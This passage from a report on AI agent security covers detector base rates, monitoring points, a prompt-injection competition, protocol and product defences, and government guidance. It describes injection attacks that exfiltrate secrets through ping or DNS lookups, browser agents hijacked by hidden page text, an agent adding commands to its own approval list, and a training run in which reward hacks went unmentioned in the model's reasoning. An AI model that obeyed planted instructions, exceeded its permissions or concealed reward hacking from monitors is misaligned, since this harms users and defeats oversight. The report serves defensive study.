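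Fewer than ten of the 1,010 alarms are real. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a call is malicious (M) once an alarm (A) has sounded, with H for a harmless call:

P(M | A) = P(M) × P(A | M) ÷ [P(M) × P(A | M) + P(H) × P(A | H)]

= 0.00001 × 0.99 ÷ [0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001]

≈ 0.0098, or just under 1 per cent.

When attacks are rare, most alarms from a "99 per cent accurate" detector can be false. People tend to expect the opposite because they overlook the base rate, or how common attacks are. Suppose agents make 100,000 harmless calls and ten malicious ones, and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless calls. Even if it caught every malicious call, only ten of its 1,010 alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but for half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless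 call in 10,000.

Axelsson applied this reasoning to a small office with a few dozen computers, a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real. Axelsson doubted that real systems could reach the lower rate while still catching most intrusions. He acknowledged that he had assumed how often intrusions occur, but the conclusion holds for any system where attacks are very rare.

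He also expected the office's one security officer to learn to ignore the alarms. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company in the example needs 84 hours of work a day, or ten to eleven full-time people. They will find something wrong about once in a hundred checks. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had become careless after far fewer prompts.

One way to reduce the problem is to have a second detector examine only the flagged calls. With the same error rates as the first, it would pass on about ten real alarms and one false one, but only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two language models may well flag the same unusual but harmless request.

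The detector could instead block calls automatically. The company then doesn't need anyone to check 1,000 false alarms, but its agents lose one harmless call in every 1,000. A task of 50 calls has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one wrongful refusal, which may be acceptable if the agent can ask its user or find another way. Automatic blocking also makes the detector the kind of monitor that Christodorescu and colleagues criticised, one that an attacker can keep testing until something gets through.

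### Why learned detectors disappointed

Machine learning seemed a natural way to find normal patterns that nobody could write down. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had worked well for recommending products and filtering spam, but hardly anyone outside research used it to detect network intrusions.

Part of their answer was that learning methods are better at recognising things similar to their examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector typically learns from normal traffic alone and treats whatever doesn't fit as suspicious. That is sensible only if the training data cover everything normal, which they rarely do because network traffic varies so much from hour to hour.

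Mistakes also do more harm here than in other uses of machine learning. A bad book recommendation is a small annoyance, but a false alarm uses up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be a disaster. Even a correct alarm may be hard to use, because if the detector reports only that some traffic was unusual, the analyst still has to find out whether it was an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Researchers also could not easily measure progress, because companies seldom share real traffic, which contains private information.

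Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning for security to choose a narrow task, state which attacks they wanted to find, and work out why a detector succeeded or failed instead of reporting only its score.

A language model can read an email or a proposed action and explain in plain words why it looks suspicious. This narrows the semantic gap, although the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. The model can also judge a case unlike any in the company's records. But Sommer and Paxson's advice to keep the task narrow suggests that a monitor has a much better chance with an agent that only pays invoices than with a general-purpose assistant, whose user may ask for almost anything.

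### Four places to watch an agent

Developers can apply detection to an agent at several points, and each gives a different view of the email assistant:

| Monitor | What it has to work with | Sign of the attack | Harmless case that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on incoming text | The stranger's email | A hidden request to forward tax records | The accountant asks for the records |
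| Second model that judges actions | The user's request and the proposed tool call | An email of tax records during a summary task | The user asked for this earlier in the conversation |
| Behaviour log | Past and present tool calls | Tax files opened, then an attachment sent to a new address | The user has changed accountants |
| Monitor of written reasoning | The text the model writes before it acts | A remark that the email wants the records forwarded | The model mentions the instruction and rejects it |

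The classifier is the only one of these that can act before the assistant has read the hostile text, so its alarms can't take into account what the assistant will do with it. Most strange instructions in email have no effect, either because the model ignores them or because the agent lacks the necessary tool, so many of the alarms are for attacks that would have failed anyway. A classifier trained on known injections works much like a signature and is similarly weak against new attacks.

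A model that judges actions, often called a guard model, can make a more useful comparison, between what the user requested and what the assistant is about to do. The user asked for a summary and a payment, but the assistant is about to email her tax records. The guard can judge that action without working out how the assistant went wrong. Its verdict does depend on how much information it is given. If it is given only the user's request, it may reject a reasonable step that an email made necessary, a problem Conseca's policies also had. If it is also given the email, it has to judge text that includes the attacker's words. Some coding agents, including Claude Code, already use a model in this way to approve actions.

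The behaviour log comes directly from Anderson's and Denning's work. It can link steps that look harmless separately, such as opening a tax file at 9.02 and sending an attachment at 9.03. It can also cover weeks of activity, whereas a guard may examine only one call. But the full pattern appears only with the last step, so a program that searches the log each night will find the theft many hours late. To stop the email, the check has to run before the mail server sends it.

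An assistant's written reasoning may explain why it acted. Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering or calling a tool, and a monitor that reads them might find that the assistant intends to forward the records because an email told it to. The tool log would show the same two calls whether the assistant had followed a hidden instruction, misunderstood its user or pursued an aim of its own. The reasoning is attractive as a record because it might distinguish these cases, and an investigator would respond quite differently to each.

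### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

These monitors have less to catch if models ignore planted instructions. A public competition measured how often models follow them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised it with the UK AI Security Institute, several AI developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI's post about the results, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, presents such contests as a way to see how systems hold up under attack. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

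The participants had to make an agent do something harmful by planting instructions in material it would read during its work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 41 scenarios in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Reflection, an AI developer that has used the competition to test its own model, says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the harms included leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system and making payments the user did not intend.

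In all, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. According to Gray Swan, none of the models withstood every attempt.

Whether 3.2 per cent is low depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt independently had a 3.2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and models and scenarios differ in difficulty, so the calculation only illustrates how quickly small risks add up. The 3.2 per cent figure is also a poor guide to how often agents are compromised in ordinary use, where most of the text they read is harmless and few attackers get hundreds of tries.

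The result roughly matches that of an earlier, separate competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports 1.8 million attacks in one month on agents based on 22 models. Over 60,000 of them made an agent break its rules. This is also a little over 3 per cent, but the tasks and models differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The two studies share several authors, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the later one. Those companies have an interest in how their models appear, although a paper that reports successful attacks on every model tested does not flatter any of them.

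Neither competition measured false alarms, since every attempt was an attack. A company choosing a monitor would also need to know the false alarm rate, for the reasons Axelsson gave. The paper dates from March 2026, and newer models may resist attacks better. Gray Swan has kept the contest going, with further rounds up to August. Reflection describes a new three-week challenge that targets agent software in commercial use and offers large prizes.

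Detectors have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt to them. Tests have to adapt too, as CAISI concluded from its own experiments with agents. A system that handles all known attacks may still have weaknesses that a red team can find.

### When a penalty reached the written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can also become less useful as evidence without any attacker. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements.

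During this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model can sometimes score well without doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. If the grader can see the model's reasoning and marks down attempts that mention a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by solving the task properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, which still earns a good score. Training can reinforce either change, even if the model has no plan to deceive.

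Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

Suppose that there were 100 hacks at the start and that the 26 per cent increase applies to the number of hacks, making 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the open mentions would have reported a modest improvement, or a large one if they had counted suspicious words instead.

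Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader no longer saw the reasoning, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in another model, but it shows that the effect can occur by accident at a company trying to avoid it. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

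The finding limits how far anyone can treat a model's reasoning as an audit log. Anderson's 1980 report recommended that each major part of a computer keep its own records, so that a clandestine user would have to control all the parts to hide what he had done. A model's reasoning gives no such protection, because the model writes it and the same training shapes both the reasoning and the actions.

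A remark such as "this email wants me to forward the tax records" is still a good reason to stop the assistant and investigate. The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. How weak depends on the model's training, which its customers can't inspect, and may also depend on how well the model can control what it writes. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its writing better than all current models in a test called CoTControl. Nobody had known this because the test did not exist when the model came out.

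A company that uses agents can check their reasoning against records that the model doesn't write. If the file store's log shows that the assistant opened the tax records, but its reasoning mentions only summarising the day's email, the mismatch is a reason to investigate.

### Harms no policy foresaw

Detection can be useful even if it doesn't stop most attacks, because it can catch harmful actions that preset rules allow. Lists, tokens and labels enforce decisions that somebody made beforehand. A shop agent that cuts every price to a penny may break none of these rules, but a monitor that compares today's prices with last week's would flag the change within minutes. An agent that sends a customer a false promise is also acting within its permissions, but a guard model or a person reviewing a sample of messages might catch it. In both cases, the defender needs a rough idea of normal business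 but doesn't have to list everything that could go wrong.

Detection also lets defenders learn about an attacker. Stoll's *Stalking the Wily Hacker* describes how an intruder broke into computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California in August 1986. The staff chose to let him continue, printed out everything he did and traced him to Germany, which took nearly a year and the help of many organisations. Shutting him out at once would have protected the laboratory, but the staff would not have learned who he was or what else he was after.

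To keep the intruder connected long enough to trace him, Stoll and his colleagues also created files of invented documents. A decoy file helps with the base-rate problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, so few of its alarms are false. An agent's owner could put fake tax records next to the real ones. The decoy would catch an assistant that searches broadly for anything valuable, but not one that goes straight to the right file. An assistant that has a good reason to search all the owner's documents might also open it by mistake.

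Detection is most valuable where people can still undo the harm. A mail server could wait ten minutes before sending an attachment to a new address, which would give a slow monitor, or the user, time to cancel the message. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, and a file store that keeps old versions can restore a deleted document. Nobody can recall stolen data, but the user can at least warn her accountant and the tax office, and withdraw the assistant's permission to send mail before it happens again.

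To trace the stranger, an investigator needs records of what the assistant read. These records are sensitive because they contain copies of the user's mail and perhaps of the tax records. Anderson warned of a smaller version of this problem in 1980, when he noted that a log of failed logins could fill up with honest users' mistyped passwords. Access to the assistant's records should be controlled at least as strictly as access to the original files, and the assistant should not be able to change the records. The investigator can use them to find the stranger's email, then search for copies in the inboxes of other people whose assistants have not yet read the morning's mail.

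## Which of these ideas are built into agent products and protocols?

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that all six of the open-source agents they examined log their actions, but none automatically searches the logs for signs of an attack. The agents' owners are in much the same position as Anderson's customer in 1980, who had years of records on tape and no program to search them.

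### Six open-source agents

Three of the agents write code on a programmer's computer: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. The other three, Browser Use, Nanobrowser and Skyvern, operate websites. These counts include partial as well as full support:

| Defence | Agents that have it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 of 6 | Keep logs that a person can read afterwards |
| Human approval | 3 of 6 | The coding agents ask before risky commands or file changes |
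| Privilege separation | 2 of 6 | OpenHands and Nanobrowser divide work between agents with different permissions |
| Access control | 1 of 6 | Codex confines commands to a sandbox |
| Flow tracking | 0 of 6 | |

The figure for access control depends on how the survey sorts defences. Gemini CLI restricts which folders the agent may read and checks commands against lists of allowed and forbidden ones. Many security specialists would call that access control, but Kim and colleagues count it as a filter on the model's output and note that the operating system adds no control. Codex runs each command in a sandbox that limits it to the project's folder and blocks network access. The user has to approve any command the model tries to run outside the sandbox.

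OpenHands relies more on the model. It has the model rate the risk of every tool call, and pauses for the user's consent if the rating is high. A model following a hidden instruction could presumably give its own call a low rating.

The survey has no column for capability tokens, but the web agents' handling of passwords is similar. Browser Use replaces secrets with placeholders before the model sees them, so a hidden instruction can't make the model repeat a password. The user also specifies which secret may go to which site. Skyvern does something similar for one-time login codes, which it fills in only on the login form.

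The survey examined versions of the agents that are now out of date, and their developers may have added defences since. It also covered only six programs, all open-source, and commercial products may differ.

The survey by Kim and colleagues examines five published vulnerabilities in another agent, AutoGPT. The developers responded to each by restricting what a hijacked agent could do or by cleaning up its output, but hostile text could still steer the model. Some of the restrictions were weak. AutoGPT checked only the first word of a command against its list, so an attacker could put a harmless command first and join a destructive one to it. Another vulnerability let a web page hide a command from the person approving it, using control codes that changed what the terminal displayed.

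### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its rules affect far more software than any single product does. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month of the kits that developers use to build with it. That figure doesn't show how many of them use the protocol's security features, which are optional. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July specification, recommends OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of the login standard described earlier, for tool servers that an agent reaches over the web. The process has five steps:

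1. The client, which is the software around the model, contacts the tool server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply identifies the login server and normally lists the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client asks the login server for a token and names the tool server where it will use it.
3. The user logs in and approves.
4. The client attaches the token to every request. The tool server has to check that the login server issued the token for use there and not at some other service.
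5. If a later request needs more scopes, the tool server refuses it and lists them. The client then asks for a new token that covers these scopes and the ones it requested before.

Authority can therefore build up during a session. If one server handled both mail and payments, the email assistant might start with permission to read messages and end with a token that can also pay invoices. An instruction hidden in a later message could then use both permissions. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, justifies this on the grounds that agents' tasks can run for a long time and need further privileges as new information turns up. Without the rule, a client could lose a permission it still needed each time it gained another. Semgrep instead proposes a fresh grant for each task.

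The protocol's maintainers also address the confused deputy directly. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on a server that passes requests to another company's service, such as a file store. The file store knows this intermediary by a single fixed ID, whichever client is behind it:

1. The user connects her assistant through the intermediary and approves the access. The file store leaves a cookie in her browser that records her approval of that ID.
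2. An attacker registers his own client with the intermediary, which lets new clients register themselves, and sends the user a link.
3. She clicks on it. The file store finds the cookie and skips the approval screen.
4. The intermediary sends the resulting login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and acts as the user.

As in Hardy's story, a program uses authority it received for one party on behalf of another. The intermediary can prevent this by asking the user to approve each client by name before it contacts the file store. But this rule protects only against malicious clients. A properly approved assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email still presents a valid token and passes every check.

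A related rule in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids "token passthrough", in which a tool server forwards the client's token to another service. The server has to obtain a separate token instead. Otherwise a client could use its token directly with the other service and avoid the tool server's limits and checks. Logs might also show the wrong source for requests, which would make an investigation harder.

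The ban leaves open how the other service should learn which user is behind a request. The programmer peteski22 (2025) found that the official servers for GitHub, Stripe and the monitoring company Grafana avoided the problem by taking one fixed credential when they started, so everything that goes through such a server has the same authority. He thought the companies' choice was rational because no standard existed for passing on the user's identity and the alternative was to build OAuth into every server. Under the July specification, servers that run on the user's own machine are still supposed to take credentials from their environment, the settings a program reads when it starts. Kim and colleagues warn that keys stored there without encryption are easier to leak. Web-based servers are now easier for companies to manage, because an extension that the official Model Context Protocol blog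 calls stable lets them assign servers to staff through their existing login system.

One small rule in the Model Context Protocol guidance goes directly against the capability tradition. A server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a shopping cart, gives the client a "handle", which the client sends back as an ordinary part of a tool call. The guidance forbids servers to accept possession of a handle as proof of who is calling, and recommends that they store the user's identity with the handle and reject anyone else who presents it. In the systems that Miller and his co-authors defended, holding the token would have been enough. The stricter rule makes sense for agents because the handle is a string that the model can read and repeat, and Boebert's old objection to capabilities still held in that case.

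The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no information flow labels so far. A server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but according to the official MCP blog, these marks are hints that clients must distrust unless they trust the server. A draft proposal listed on the MCP website, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", would presumably come closer to labels.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks, follows the list tradition more closely. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, explains that version 1.0 of A2A requires an authorization check on every operation. An agent that asks for a list of tasks sees only those it has access to, and the server checks access before it reveals whether a task exists. However, the standard doesn't define what permissions granted during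 a task cover, how long they last or how to revoke them. The 2025 version of A2A also left developers to decide how agents obtain their credentials. A bookkeeping agent could therefore follow the protocol and still hold a payment token that permits much more than its work requires.

### Claude Code's three layers

Anthropic's Claude Code combines defences from several traditions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three defences: permission rules, an optional sandbox enforced by the operating system, and a model that assesses proposed actions. An attack from August 2025 helps show how these defences differ.

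The attacker hid an instruction in a code file that made Claude Code read secret keys from the project's settings and then run "ping", a command that tests whether another computer responds, on an address containing those keys. "Ping" has to look up an address before it can contact the computer, and that lookup sent the keys to a server the attacker controlled.

The permission rules, which determined what commands Claude Code could run without asking, come from the access control list tradition. Rules like these depend on their author knowing what each command can do. Many commands that could send data to unknown places needed the user's approval, but Anthropic had mistakenly let "ping" run without it.

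The sandbox is a reference monitor in the sense of the 1972 Air Force study, and it also provides the confinement that Lampson described. If it blocks all outside connections, including address lookups, no command the attacker chooses can send the data out, so nobody has to know in advance that "ping" is dangerous. But the sandbox is optional, and users who leave it off depend on the other two layers. The version of Codex that Kim and colleagues examined had its sandbox on by default.

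The assessing model belongs to the intrusion detection tradition. It can flag a command that seems out of place, such as one that tests a strange address during a programming task, even if the command isn't on any list. In the experiment with paid testers described earlier, it missed about one dangerous command in nine. An attacker who can keep rewording an instruction may get past it more often than the fixed commands in that test did.

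None of the three layers labels the keys as secret when Claude Code reads them. A flow rule would have blocked the lookup because of the data in the address, but still allowed the same command to test an ordinary address.

### Browsers that lost their walls

Agents have also weakened a protection that web users already had. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code from one website from reading a user's pages on another. A blog open in one tab, for example, can't read the user's bank balance in another. In January 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that an agent added to the browser gets the same access to accounts as the user and mixes text from every site in a single conversation.

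In one demonstration, the user asked the agent to summarise a page that contained hidden instructions. Following them, the agent opened another site where she was logged in, and the browser automatically sent her login cookies with the request. The agent then read her name from the page and opened a web address containing it. The researchers could also get data out when the agent was allowed to visit only approved sites. They had it request a non-existent subdomain of Wikipedia that began with the stolen text, which leaked through the address lookup, as in the Claude Code attack.

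The other attacks did different kinds of harm:

- A direct message on Instagram made the agent reveal the user's contacts and parts of her messages when she asked for a summary.
- A web page made the agent log the user into an account that the attacker controlled, where she might enter private information.
- A document made the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, and hid the trick by having it describe the document as being about butterflies.

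Trail of Bits doesn't name the browsers because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. As a result, outsiders can't easily check whether the makers have fixed the flaws.

The quickest fix is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. The agent then can't read her accounts or act in them, but that access is much of the reason people want a browser with an agent. She could log in again whenever the agent needed an account, but this would interrupt her more often. Trail of Bits also suggests a separate tool for each service, which would limit the agent on less common sites. Another of its suggestions is to preview everything the agent reads, but few people would check a long document carefully.

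For the longer term, the company proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every site and file that has contributed text to the conversation:

| Sources in the conversation | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | To any site |
| One | Only to that site |
| Two or more | None |

This is a very simple form of information flow control, with the list as the label. The rule would have stopped the theft of the user's name, but it would also stop the agent from reading an invoice on one site and paying it on another. Web search mixes text from many sites, so under this rule the agent could search only at the start of a conversation.

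### Labels in Microsoft's products

Microsoft has gone furthest in bringing full flow labels into products, although most of its work is still experimental. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post from a project whose leaders also worked on FIDES, describes four pieces of software:

- **GitHub Copilot CLI**, a coding agent, can keep a label for everything in its context. Users have to turn this on with an experimental setting. It covers selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server and no other servers yet.
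- **GitHub's MCP server** can attach labels to its results if the client asks for them. It labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted.
- **Microsoft Agent Framework**, a kit for building agents, includes a security module that hides untrusted text from the main model, as FIDES does. Developers can switch it on in their agent's configuration.
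- **An open-source gateway** adds labels and policies to MCP servers that lack them.

Microsoft also plans to propose labels and flow policies as an addition to MCP. Its software currently puts them in a field that the protocol reserves for extra information. Clients that don't support labels can ignore the field and work as before, but they won't enforce the policies.

In one of Microsoft's examples, which involves no attacker, a user called Alex asks an agent to answer his unread mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarter's sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, its label permits only Alex to read what it writes, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could send the reply automatically.

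For each tool on a new server, whoever sets up the labels must give the gateway a description of the tool's output, a short program that labels its results, and a policy. Microsoft suggests a shortcut that relies on MCP's existing hints. For example, the agent could freely use a read-only tool that has no contact with the outside world, but would need the user's approval to use a destructive one. However, a dishonest server could describe a dangerous tool as harmless.

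GitHub's labels are also coarse. Treating a private repository as trusted assumes nobody has copied a stranger's text into it. Programmers often do that when they paste in an error report or add someone else's code.

Willison (2025) describes a still simpler scheme, proposed by Tim Kellogg, for people who build their own agents. They colour a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted text and blue if it can do something critical, then keep the two colours apart. Somebody still has to label every tool and every source of data, which Kellogg calls "the chore".

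### Does the least adopted idea address the commonest failure?

At first sight, developers have neglected the defence they need most. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven real attacks on agents by the security principles that failed. The paper's summary table and its descriptions of the attacks disagree in places, so both counts appear here:

| Principle that failed | Summary table | Descriptions |
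|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Protecting the trusted computing base from tampering | 2 | 3 |
| Allowing for human error | 2 | 1 |

The two counts for least privilege differ because of SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. A malicious document or website planted an instruction in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker in the address of an invisible image. The description lists both excess privilege and bad information flow as causes, because the app could contact any server at any time, but the table omits excess privilege. The other differences come from attacks on Cursor, a code editor, and Operator, ChatGPT's browsing agent. On either count, excess privilege played a part in more than half of the attacks, and bad information flow played a part in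 all of them.

None of the six agents in Kim and colleagues' survey has flow tracking, so the least adopted of the traditions does match the most common failure. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a collection of successful prompt injections was almost bound to contain many flow failures. In nearly every case, an attacker's text led an agent to do something harmful. An information flow specialist would call that a flow failure by definition, since untrusted data influenced an action that should depend on trusted data. Most of the attacks also stole data, which is the other kind of flow failure.

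The sample is also narrow. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose site, Embrace the Red, is one of the paper's listed affiliations. None of the six surveyed agents is among the products attacked, so the two tables can't show that a lack of flow tracking harmed any particular agent.

The paper suggests specific defences for nine of the attacks, but names information flow control for only one, the attack on Operator. For Devin, a coding agent that leaked secret keys, it recommends a sandbox that stops the agent from contacting arbitrary servers, and a ban on reading files of secrets unless the task requires it. An attacker could persuade Amp, another coding agent, to add dangerous commands to its own list of approved ones, so the paper recommends preventing the agent from changing the settings file. Ordinary access control, strictly applied, would therefore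 have stopped several of the attacks that count as flow failures.

The case for flow control is strongest when an agent needs both the private data and a way to send information out. Alex's agent must be able to read Priya's figures and write to Marco. Removing either permission would stop it from answering his mail, whereas a label blocks only the reply that might contain the figures.

Developers were not asked in any of these sources why they chose their defences, but the drawbacks the sources describe fit the pattern. Kim and colleagues report that existing ways of tracking flows through a model slow agents down considerably. Tests of FIDES showed that label creep also makes agents less useful. Labels are of little use unless both the tool and the agent can process them, and MCP doesn't yet offer a standard way to exchange them. A developer can add a log or an approval prompt to a single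 product without waiting for others to agree on a standard.

Developers use some flow rules under other names. When Codex runs a command without a network connection, the command can't send out any files, even though Codex hasn't identified which ones are secret. This restriction causes few problems for a program that edits code in one folder, but an email assistant can't work under it because it has to send data to other people.

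## What do standards bodies and governments ask for?

Governments and standards bodies have so far responded to AI agents with advice, voluntary practices and requests for comment. None of the main documents requires a company to change a product. But companies often copy official advice into contracts and audits, so it can influence which defences they buy.

Many of the documents come from NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI centre, CAISI, is now called CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. Recent US documents also use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. Their "SI agents" are still generative models with software that lets them use tools.

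### Asking for advice, January to April 2026

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common flaws in web software, published a top 10 list of risks for AI agents in December 2025. The first three are goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privilege. The hidden instruction in the user's email involves all three, because it redirects the assistant, which then uses its mail tool for theft with permissions inherited from the user. The list is advice for developers and has no legal force.

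In January, CAISI issued a request for information on securing agents to help it write guidelines. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists what respondents asked for most often. One request was a deterministic policy layer, essentially a reference monitor, in which ordinary code enforces fixed rules outside the model. Respondents also wanted agents to have their own identities with narrow credentials, least privilege for every tool, monitoring that can undo an agent's actions, and more human oversight where the risk is higher. Labels that follow data are not among the most frequent requests.

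The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains some of the login standards involved, admitted in its reply that identity systems are still maturing, even though people and agents expect detailed answers from them.

Respondents also frequently asked for an agent "overlay". An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. NIST had proposed overlays for single agents and for teams of agents in August 2025, and respondents were still asking for one in March 2026. US federal agencies have to select their controls from SP 800-53, so an agent overlay could come closer to a binding rule than other NIST advice does.

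On 5 February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working demonstrations of security technology, published a paper about agent identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project with five areas of interest:

- telling agents apart from people
- deciding what agents may do
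- linking each agent to the user it acts for
- logging its actions
- tracking where its prompts and data came from

The first four belong to the access list tradition or support it, and the fifth belongs to information flow control.

The paper considers six standards, including the Model Context Protocol and OAuth. OpenID Connect adds proof of who has logged in. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. SCIM automates creating and removing accounts across many systems, which would help with the problem of retired agents that South described. Next Generation Access Control is a form of attribute-based access control that can change its rules in response to events.

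Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection. Conseca, macaroons and CaMeL are attempts to answer questions like these, though the paper mentions none of them. Booth and colleagues also postpone the question of agents that cross between organisations, where South found large gaps. The first phase would cover only agents inside a company, not those from untrusted outside sources.

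The project has moved slowly. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) counted more than 600 formal responses to the paper but, in November, still described the demonstration as planned. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The centre has yet to publish a draft project description, the step before it chooses companies to work with. In February NIST also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry standards for agents. Neither the initiative nor the identity project has placed any obligation on developers.

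### An identity for every run, and actions that people can undo

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, made a more specific proposal in April. Its *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) argues that ordinary identity management fails for agents because it assumes long-lived human accounts, while agents may exist only briefly, update themselves and act for many users at once. The coalition would give each agent a short-lived, unique identity bound to claims that a service can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. The service would check the identity and the claims at every critical operation.

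This partly answers Miller and his co-authors, who complained in 2003 that list systems treated all of a user's programs alike. If an attacker replaced the assistant's code, its signature would no longer match and the bank would refuse the payment. But a prompt injection changes neither the code nor the model, so an assistant that had just read the stranger's email would still pass the check.

On 1 May, security agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance. CyberScoop's news report *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* lists five kinds of risk: excessive privilege, flawed design or configuration, behaviour the designers didn't intend, failures that spread through networks of agents, and poor accountability. The agencies' advice on identity resembles the coalition's. They say each agent should have a cryptographically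 secured identity, use short-lived credentials, and encrypt its communication with other agents and services.

The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions, and they say the system's designers should decide which actions those are. This rules out relying on the model's own risk ratings, as OpenHands does.

The most distinctive advice is that, while security methods are still immature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Containment is familiar from Lampson's work on confinement. Reversibility doesn't clearly belong to any of the four traditions, although access rules can enforce it. For example, an access list can let the assistant move messages to the wastebasket but not delete them permanently. The assistant then takes a little longer to free up storage, but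 the user can recover a message that it removed by mistake. There is no similar option for reading and sending tax records, because the user can't undo the theft.

CyberScoop reports that the agencies want companies to add agents to their existing security frameworks and don't see a need for an entirely new security discipline. The agencies acknowledge that those frameworks don't yet cover some of the risks.

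### Why NIST starts with identity

NIST gave its reasons for the same approach in August. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on the comments about the concept paper, describes agent developers as repeating mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate:

| Common practice | What can go wrong | NIST's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an agent the user's password | Nobody can tell which of them acted | Give the agent its own identity, tied to the user's |
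| Using long-lived keys and tokens | Anyone who finds one in a log or settings file can use it | Issue short-lived tokens for one service |
| Granting broad permissions | The agent may delete a whole dataset while trying an unexpected route | Grant narrow permissions and reduce them at each delegation |
| Running the agent in the user's local account | It acts as the user, with all her access | Run it in a sandbox or another hardened environment |
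| Relying on the user's approval | She gets into the habit of clicking "allow" | Ask less often, for example by having her approve a plan |

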